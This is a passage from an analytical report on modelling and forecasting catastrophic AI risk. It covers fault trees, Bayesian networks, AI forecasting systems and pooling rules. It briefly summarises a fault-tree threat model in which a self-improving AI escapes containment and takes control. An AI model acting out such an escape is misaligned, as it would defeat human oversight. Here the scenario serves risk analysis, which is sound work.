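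Yudkowsky has identified real mistakes in how people use the formula, but they don't show that the formula itself is wrong. Silver's forecast is a single case that Yudkowsky picked because it had gone wrong. The objections give a reason to read Carlsmith's 5% as an estimate for one route to disaster and to expect the full risk from AI to be higher. They don't show how much higher, and Carlsmith's estimates for the individual steps could be too high.

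### Fault trees and influence diagrams

Engineers have a way of including several routes in one model. A fault tree starts with the disaster at the top and works downwards through the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the events are independent, the formulas for two of them are:

AND: p × q  
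OR: 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Suppose a reactor loses its cooling if the main pump and the backup pump both fail, or if a pipe bursts. If the chance of failure is 1% for the main pump, 10% for the backup and 0.05% for the pipe, the chance that both pumps fail is 0.1%, and the total chance of losing cooling is about 0.15%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop, explains that a fault tree like this also identifies the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the disaster. In this example, one set is the failure of both pumps and the other is the burst pipe. An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from an initial event such as a loss of coolant to its possible outcomes, which depend on which safety systems work.

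Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a disaster much like the one that worried Vinge. In their scenario, people build a "seed" AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than they are, takes control of the world and causes a catastrophe. An AND gate joins six conditions:

- It is possible for AI to reach superintelligence by improving itself.
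- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

The tree branches below these conditions. For example, the seed AI could be a program with a new design or a copy of a human brain. Barrett and Baum also add branches for "other" possibilities at many points, which partly addresses the complaint about missing routes. An analyst would still have to assign a probability to possibilities nobody had thought of.

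They left out probabilities because they thought estimating them rigorously would require much more research. They were also unsure of the structure, and labeled two gates in their model of safety measures "AND/OR?" because they didn't know whether one working measure would be enough or all of them would have to work.

Choosing the wrong gate can change the answer more than a poor estimate does. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but in their next sentence they join the same two failures with "and". If the chances of these failures are 50% and 20%, the total is 60% with "or" and 10% with "and". "And" makes more sense, since there would be no superintelligence to contain if the limits on self-improvement held.

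Barrett and Baum combine the tree with an influence diagram to show what people could do about the risk. In an influence diagram, arrows show how one event affects the probability of another, and some boxes stand for decisions. One decision is whether to set up boards that review risky research. The boards might work well against a large project to imitate parts of the brain but badly against an AI that emerged from existing networks, so the diagram has a separate arrow from this decision to each type of AI. If probabilities were added, a government could use the diagram to compare the boards with other precautions, such as funding research on safe goals.

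The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, which published a summary report in 2022, covered a wider range of questions. It mapped the main hypotheses in the debate about catastrophic AI and the connections between them. The map doesn't supply probabilities, but the project built software that could accept people's own. Such a map can show that two people who disagree about the overall probability agree on most of the steps, as Carlsmith and the superforecasters did about incentives.

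Some recent work deliberately maps the routes to catastrophe without estimating their probabilities. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces routes from hazard to harm for six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control, to find places where people could intervene. Chin also points out that small failures in complex systems can interact and feed back on one another. A simple sequence of steps describes such disasters poorly, which is a problem for any chain of conditions about the gradual loss of control.

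### Risk assessment from nuclear power and spaceflight

Probabilistic risk assessment combines such trees with estimates of how much harm each outcome would do. It became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme, and the nuclear industry uses it to find the sequences of failures most likely to damage a reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a workbook for AI developers and regulators. Assessors trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm in society, record their evidence and assumptions, and get a report card of estimated risks.

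Engineers can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its transformers and circuit breakers. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing its reliability to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

They therefore ask for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. This avoids false precision, but the bands widen quickly as steps are added to the chain. If two steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of both is between 0.01% and 1%. With a third such step, the top of the range is a thousand times the bottom.

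The non-profit SaferAI has concentrated on cybercrime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes its general method, which follows each scenario step by step from a hazard (usually something an AI model can do) to a harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method in nine risk models, which link the added risk to AI's benchmark scores.

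Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is 100 × 10 × 0.02 × $1 million = $20 million a year. If AI with a certain benchmark score lets each group attempt 15 attacks and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $45 million, of which AI accounts for $25 million. The weakest part of such a calculation is the link between the score and the success rate, because a benchmark doesn't include a company's security staff trying to stop the attack. As *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* notes, attackers also keep adapting to new defences, so a model built on past data soon goes out of date.

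SaferAI's method uses Bayesian networks, which resemble influence diagrams without the decisions. Their advantage over a fixed chain is that an analyst can enter new evidence and recalculate everything that depends on it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model can run a certain kind of attack alone. The yearly risk of a major incident is 5% if it can and 1% if it can't, so the overall risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. The developer then runs a test that capable models pass 90% of the time and other models pass 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to:

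(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

The risk of a major incident rises to about 3.8%. If the company had promised not to release a model with a risk above 3%, it would now have to add safeguards or hold the model back. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set and check such limits, drawing on benchmarks and red teaming.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* concludes that most analyses of AI catastrophe describe how harm could come about, but not in a form that helps much with setting thresholds or choosing between precautions.

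### Modelling the speed-up itself

Carlsmith's chain does not depend on the rapid self-improvement that a singularity would involve. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey about such self-improvement. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would become three times as fast, and then the chance that this would transform society.

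The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Forecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, to use a round number, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years.

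The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The forecasters then supposed that, by 2027, AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. This evidence would therefore remove most of the disagreement about acceleration. High scores on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take about a day, would not reduce the disagreement, because many forecasters already expected AI to reach them.

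The groups disagreed widely about what would follow. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption in a single year. The experts' median estimates were above 18% for all four events, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, so they remained far apart. Experts generally thought such an acceleration implied AGI, while superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his report had also disagreed mainly about the effects of powerful AI, not its arrival.

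The survey had eighteen participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so a larger survey could easily produce different medians. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR says the eight don't represent AI experts in general.

The AI Futures Model, built by some of the people behind *AI 2027*, simulates the acceleration instead of relying on people's guesses. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The model then estimates how long it would take to go from that to AI that matches the top human experts at almost every mental task, and then to superintelligence.

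The original version predicted when the automated coder would arrive from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. Its developers came to see this as a serious weakness, because nobody knows what length of task would correspond to replacing every programmer. An update in 2026 added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. They give the most weight to the speed-up method, which they explain with a simple calculation. It assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals, where u is how many times as fast programmers work with AI as without it.

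Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the developers, estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed at the time of the update, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to u = 20. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matter:

| Estimate changed | Months until the automated coder |
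|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| The automated coder corresponds to u = 32 | 25 |
| u − 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| AI speeds up programmers by only 4% at the start | 44 |

The 4% comes from a METR study that found speed-ups of between 4% and 20%. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of four times, though they may well have overestimated it. Disagreement about the current speed-up, which researchers could measure today, changes the forecast by almost two years, while the much vaguer question of what counts as full automation changes it by a few months.

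The full model includes the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that leads to better AI. The 2026 update also accounted for the time developers need to train a new model before they can benefit from better software. This made the fastest take-offs less likely.

Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three methods gave him similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for each, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that supported their existing views. Another developer's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. That developer lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for anything the model left out, much as Ord and colleagues recommend for any argument that might be wrong.

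The developers' forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out the possibility that governments slow it down. Because the model does not cover harm, it could replace at most the first estimate in a chain like Carlsmith's.

### Epidemics, with and without safeguards

Forecasters can also use conditions to compare policies. LEAP's estimates are conditional on slow or rapid progress, which nobody can simply choose. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, instead asked about measures that governments and companies could adopt. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

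| Condition | Median expert's yearly risk | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| Large language models gain certain abilities | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same abilities, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The right-hand column assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. The safeguards are protections on the AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. The experts estimate that these would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI adds to the yearly risk. If each epidemic kills 100,000 people, the safeguards would save an expected 1,100 lives a year, which a government could weigh against their cost. The published summary gives only one figure for the two measures together, so readers can't tell from it whether either would be enough alone.

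One of the abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The median respondent expected AI to do this after 2030, but existing models already matched the team when the researchers gave them the test.

This makes the 1.5% much more relevant, but doesn't establish it as the current risk. The experts were considering several abilities, and a test score is only indirect evidence that AI would help someone cause an epidemic. They were also imagining the 2030s, when there might be better defences or more people able to misuse the technology. The researchers could find out how much these differences matter by asking the same experts again, now that they know the result.

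## Forecasts made by AI models

AI models can update a forecast in minutes, whereas surveying a panel of experts again takes weeks. Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has used four models to update its forecasts of catastrophe every week. The best AI systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters on questions that resolve within months, but nobody has been able to check how well they forecast catastrophes decades ahead.

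### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns from text collected before a certain date, so it needs recent news to make forecasts. Programmers provide this with a "scaffold", a program that guides the model through searching, reading and reasoning to produce a probability.

Metaculus runs simple forecasting bots in its own tournaments. The software searches for news and gives the model a summary, along with the date, the question and the rules for settling it. The model must write down how much time is left, what the answer would be if nothing changed, and one way each answer could come about, and then give a probability. The software repeats this step five times and combines the results. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions, but following it in a forecast about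 a singularity would mean assuming part of the answer, because the forecast depends on how fast the world will change.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes a more elaborate system by the company Cassi AI that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number. More reasoning seems to help. Metaculus ran eight models with and without extra reasoning, and each scored better with it.

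In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking a system made by FutureSearch for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes, at a cost of $8, it produced an estimate of 7% and cited 212 sources. Its reasons were that over 200 viruses cause colds, that fifty years of work on vaccines had failed, and that few people would bother with a daily nasal spray for a mild illness. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement suggests that the systems can reproduce a skilled person's judgement, but all three forecasts could still be wrong.

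### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched them.

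ForecastBench converts accuracy into an index:

100 × (1 − √B)

Here B is the average squared error in the probability of "yes", adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 100. Someone who always answers 50% has a B of 0.25 and scores 50. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by autumn superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI systems 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61.

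"Parity" here means that the institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between a system and the superforecasters. For each system, it calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, about 0.15 for two from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. High p-values do not prove equality, because a small test can miss a real difference. The institute also thought the results were more consistent with parity than with AI having overtaken people.

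The human forecasts are a weak basis for the comparison. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a reanalysis of the data, the human score on market questions is based on 57 resolved questions, which 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024. The AI systems answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone, although teams do better, and hardly updated their forecasts. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

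Dominus also found that market prices account for much of the score. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's own probability from ten days before their answers are due, and it gave the superforecasters the same help. These were the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecast | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's basic models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
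| The price itself, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The basic models did little better than guessing without the market price, and when given it, they would have scored higher by copying it. Of 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was clearly better once he allowed for having run so many tests. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest. The best systems can search the web, so they would probably do much better than 51.5 without the price. But forecasts of human extinction have no informative market price to start from, because nobody could collect on a winning bet.

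### Results on Metaculus

Metaculus has fresher human forecasts. In each of its tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") competes with the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. The bots cannot see the Pros' answers. If an event happens, the bots' score for that question is:

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A negative score means the Pros were more accurate. The right-hand column below illustrates each average by showing the probability the bots would have given to an event that happened if the Pros had given it 80%.

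| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The summer difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). For the spring tournament, Metaculus also gives a 95% confidence interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, which is more informative than a p-value because it shows how far apart the teams are likely to be. At the end least favourable to the bots, they would have given a probability of 76% where the Pros gave 80%.

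Individually, the Pros still do better than the bots. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, four of the ten Pros beat every bot. Nine had done so in the spring. In the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter, people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot came third. On 20 August, a bot was leading the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. De Neufville, who works with the company behind the third-placed bot, regards the cups as exhibition matches rather than strict tests. He thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. For one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

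All the questions in the spring tournament were about events between January and May 2026. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

AIRO applies the same kind of system to catastrophes. It uses the four eligible AI models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by general ability, with no more than one from each family. At the launch in September 2026, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

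Each model does its own research. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains, it chooses its searches, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. AIRO then takes the unweighted median of the four answers, which is the average of the middle two. These were the medians on 10 September 2026 for an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population:

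| Period | Caused by AI | From any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The figures imply that the danger from AI is greatest between 2030 and 2050, when it averages about 0.28 percentage points a year, compared with about 0.13 after 2050. The estimate for 2050 is three times the 2% that LEAP's experts gave a few months earlier.

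The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the middle two average 6% and neither can be above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. Three models therefore gave broadly similar forecasts, while the fourth was much lower and close to the human experts' figure. The choice of models could greatly affect the median. If the middle two forecasts were both 6%, and a new model that forecast 1.5% replaced one of those models, the median would fall from 6% to 3.75% without any change in the world. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would show how much of a change in the median came from the replacement.

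AIRO also examines how the risk depends on progress in AI. Each model first forecasts the highest score that any AI will have on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months. The median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the risks again, assuming that progress reaches the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a score it gives a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that this assumption raised the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. Multiplying the median of 0.47% by this factor gives about 0.67%.

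The increase is much smaller than the twelvefold difference between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios for the same date. But LEAP compared two very different worlds in 2030, whereas AIRO compares six months of fairly fast progress with the models' overall forecast.

### A panel of simulated experts

Language models can also imitate a Delphi study. In February 2026, researchers proposed giving models the roles of experts with different backgrounds and taking them through the usual rounds of estimates and revisions. Researchers can rerun the simulated study whenever new evidence appears, whereas a study with human experts takes months.

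The quantities that such panels estimate usually have no known true value, so the researchers tested conditions that any reliable method would have to meet. The estimates should be accurate and well calibrated on related quantities whose values are known, and they should improve as the models receive more relevant information. The researchers also compared the results with those of human panels and examined the quality of the reasoning.

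One study tested AI models' estimates about cybersecurity risks that AI increases and about the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea-level rise, using three benchmarks and three earlier expert studies. The estimates improved as the models received more evidence, and they agreed with the human panels on most quantities. The correlation between the estimates and the known values was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

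These are good results, but a method can pass all the tests and still give wrong estimates of the quantities that matter. A high correlation mainly shows that the models can rank things correctly and space them sensibly. The correlation would still be 1 if every estimate were exactly ten times too high, so the separate calibration check is important. The known values also have to resemble the unknown ones. The difficulty of a set of hacking tasks for an AI system is a reasonable stand-in for some cyber risks, but no set of known values resembles the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI.

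### What cheap forecasts make possible

A researcher can ask a model the same question a hundred times to see how much its answers vary, which would exhaust a human panel. At $8 a forecast, a hundred forecasts would cost $800. The researcher can also change the wording or remove one piece of evidence to see whether the answer changes. If the answer fell sharply when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage, as the public's did in the experiment run alongside the XPT, neither answer would deserve much trust.

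Another check is whether the forecasts are consistent with each other. AIRO's overall forecast should be the average of its forecasts for faster and slower progress, weighted by how likely each is. If the risk by 2030 averages 0.67% across the faster half of possible outcomes, it has to average 0.27% across the slower half, because 0.5 × 0.67% + 0.5 × 0.27% = 0.47%, the overall forecast. A forecast of 0.4% for the slower half would be inconsistent with the other two. Forecasts that pass this check can still be wrong, for example if they are all ten times too high.

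### Four models and their shared sources

AIRO's forecasts only weakly confirm human forecasts, because the models may have read the human ones. The XPT results and many other estimates of AI risk have been public for years, and a model with web access can find newer ones. AIRO's models did not simply copy LEAP, since their median for 2050 is three times as high. But if they had matched LEAP's 2%, nobody could have told whether they had reached it independently. Researchers could estimate the influence of human forecasts by comparing the models' answers with and without those forecasts in the search results, although they could not easily remove what a model had learned in training.

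The models also tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different models, and calculates that three such models provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. The usual formula gives 1.2 for both three and four models, so adding a fourth would contribute almost nothing. The errors of AIRO's own models may be more or less correlated than this, and the correlation on questions about catastrophe is unknown because those questions have no outcomes yet.

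AIRO's way of choosing models probably makes the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that models from the same company made more similar errors. Accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. AIRO picks the most capable models, and the first four came from only two companies.

A panel of models might forecast better if it includes a slightly weaker model that makes different mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best combinations on Metaculus questions mixed accurate models whose forecasts differed. Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts were less like those of other leading models. But variety alone is not enough. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros,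 while the top ten scored −0.26.

The forecasts from AIRO's four models range from 1.5% to 7.5%, which shows that the models are not copies of each other. But the true probability could still lie well outside that range if all four learned the same mistaken assumption from the same articles.

### Conditions, causes and AI progress

In his November 2026 account, Alexander describes three kinds of question that AI forecasters have not yet shown they can answer well, and AIRO depends on at least two of them.

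About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition meant. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that the models were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute was preparing a new test. Until the results are known, AIRO's factor of 1.42 deserves less confidence than AIRO's unconditional forecasts.

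A government would also want to know about causes. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy will be weak if the Democrats win an election. They may win because the economy is already weak, so the forecast could be accurate even if their victory doesn't harm the economy. AIRO's factor of 1.42 has the same weakness as LEAP's scenarios, since a race between companies could raise both AI's scores and the risk.

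The institute has found a way to test causal forecasts using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's effect, then compare it with what an AI predicted. The real world is much harder to forecast than a game, but the experiment could show whether models are worse at causal questions than at ordinary ones.

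The third difficulty is predicting progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so soon afterwards. If AIRO's models also underestimate progress, their conditional forecasts imply that their estimate for 2030 is somewhat too low, unless they also overestimate how dangerous powerful AI would be.

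Alexander himself hesitated to accept AI forecasts that conflicted with his views. He asked two AI systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centres, which people in his movement were working hard to bring about. One system gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably too different from those the systems had forecast well, but admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject their forecasts the first time they challenged his worldview. The same doubt about unfamiliar questions applies to an AI forecast of catastrophe in 2050, whether the number is alarming or reassuring.

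## Pooling several forecasts of the same event

An analyst who wants a single probability from several forecasters, human or AI, has to pool their answers. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. If two people had made those forecasts, common pooling rules would give pooled probabilities from 0.29% to 1.69%. Each rule is right in some situations, so the analyst first has to judge why the forecasters disagree.

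### Means, medians and odds

The simplest rule is the mean of the probabilities:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The mean of the two XPT figures is (0.38% + 3%) / 2 = 1.69%. The mean is exactly right if one of the forecasters is right and each is equally likely to be the one. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts. Someone who thinks the questioner was equally likely to mean either should answer 55%. The dispute over AI may likewise be between two pictures of the world, only one of which can be true.

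AIRO uses the median, which makes sense when a few forecasts may be badly wrong, because it doesn't depend on how extreme they are. When there are only two forecasts, the median equals the mean.

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

A probability p corresponds to odds of o = p/(1 − p), and the pooled odds convert back to a probability as o/(1 + o). The odds for 0.38% and 3% are 0.003814 and 0.03093. The pooled odds are √(0.003814 × 0.03093) = 0.01086, or a probability of 1.07%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds ("log-odds") gives the same answer.

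Geometric pooling suits forecasters who each hold part of the evidence about the same event. It uses odds because evidence multiplies them. For example, if a test result is three times as likely when an event is coming as when it is not, seeing that result triples the odds of the event. *Geometric Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, imagines two people who start with the same beliefs about a coin that may be biased. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. If they geometrically pool their probabilities for each possible bias, they end up with the beliefs of someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. This is the right balance of heads and tails, but they should be more certain because they have seen 200 tosses between them, and the rule averages their evidence instead of adding it up.

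The choice of rule matters more when forecasters disagree more. At the end of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants' median for an existential catastrophe was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%:

Mean: (20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.1%  
Geometric mean of odds: √(0.25 × 0.0012014) = 0.0173, or 1.7%

The mean is almost exactly half the higher forecast. If the sceptics had said one in a billion, the mean would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.0016%.

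The same contrast appears with outliers. The table below adds a third forecast, 1 in 15 million, to the two XPT figures. This is the median probability of human extinction that members of the public gave when they had to answer in the form "1 in X".

| Third forecast | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 50% | 17.8% | 3% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 15 million | 1.1% | 0.38% | 0.02% |

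The mean is most sensitive to high outliers, and the geometric mean to very low ones. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) mentions the geometric mean's sensitivity to probabilities near zero. A single forecast of zero would make the geometric mean zero. Analysts can set a minimum probability, but that minimum may then determine the result. Aitchison and colleagues keep their pooled forecasts between 5% and 95%, which does little harm on a question such as whether a company will announce a share sale. The same limits would raise any pool of the XPT's extinction forecasts to 5%.

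### Advantages of each rule

The mean has a guarantee that the geometric mean lacks. For any set of forecasts and either outcome:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the forecasts − their average squared distance from the mean

The last term can't be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the forecasters' average squared error. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that this argument does not extend to averaging log-odds, which gives the geometric mean of the odds. For example, if the catastrophe that the two groups forecast at 20% and 0.12% happens, their squared errors average 0.819. The mean's squared error is 0.809, but the geometric mean's is 0.966. If the catastrophe does not happen, the geometric mean does better, with an error of 0.0003 compared with 0.010 for the mean.

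Means also add up correctly. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance of happening in the first half of the century and a 9% chance in the second, while another gives 9% and 1%. If the disaster can happen only once, both put the total at 10%. The means are 5% for each half, which add up to the same 10%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives about 3.1% for each half, which adds up to only about 6.1%.

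The geometric mean is easier to update when new evidence arrives. If a discovery doubles every forecaster's odds, it also doubles the pooled odds, so the analyst doesn't need to ask everyone again. With forecasts of 20% and 0.12%, the same discovery would multiply the odds implied by the arithmetic mean by only 1.8.

Tammet and colleagues measured the cost of choosing the wrong pooling rule by simulating a gambler who splits all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the pooled probability. When the two forecasters had independent evidence, a gambler who used the mean had about 1/478 as much money after 100 bets as one who used the correct rule. When only one of two readings of the question applied, the mean was the correct rule, and a gambler who used the geometric mean had 13% less money after 100 bets than one who used the mean.

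The geometric mean may be a less safe compromise for forecasts of catastrophe than these results suggest, because those forecasts are more extreme than most of the simulated ones. In the simulation with independent evidence, every forecast was between 5% and 95%. If the forecasts were always 20% and 0.12%, and their arithmetic mean was correct, a gambler who used the geometric mean would expect to lose far more than in the simulation. After 100 bets, they would typically have less than a ten-thousandth of the money they could have had by using the arithmetic mean.

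### Extremising

Pooled forecasts are often too close to 0.5, so analysts sometimes move them closer to 0 or 1, which is called extremising. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1, which multiplies the average log-odds by d.

The case for extremising is that forecasters may have private information. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, describe a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert who sees one toss land heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. If two experts see different tosses and both land heads, the pooled forecast should be 3/4, but any average of their forecasts gives 2/3. If they saw the same toss, 2/3 is correct and extremising would make the forecast worse.

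*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) turned this idea into a model. Each expert knows a fraction of all the information that determines an event, and any two experts share some of it. The model calculates how much to extremise the average forecast, using a scale similar to log-odds. If two experts each know 30% of the information and share none of it, the analyst should multiply the average of their forecasts on that scale by 2.6. The factor falls to 1.4 if they share half of what they know, and to 1, which means no extremising, if they share all of it.

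An analyst rarely knows how much forecasters share. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore looked for a factor that would do reasonably well in the worst case, as long as each additional forecaster contributes less new information than the one before. For n forecasters, it is:

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

This factor is 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.62 for ten, and it never exceeds √3, or about 1.73. Someone with all the information held by two forecasters could achieve a lower squared error than the base rate does. A plain average of the two forecasts always achieves at least 70.6% of that improvement, and extremising raises the guarantee to 76.0%. The factor for two forecasters is also close to the 1.2 that Tammet and colleagues found to be best in a simulation where two forecasters shared one observation and each had one private observation.

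The guarantee does not hold when pieces of information are useful only together. Suppose two experts each see a different coin toss, and the question is whether the tosses match. Both experts say 50%, although together they know the answer. No pooling rule can recover that answer from their probabilities.

### The missing base rate

Applying d = 1.29 to the two XPT figures gives:

0.01086^1.29 ≈ 0.0029, or 0.29%

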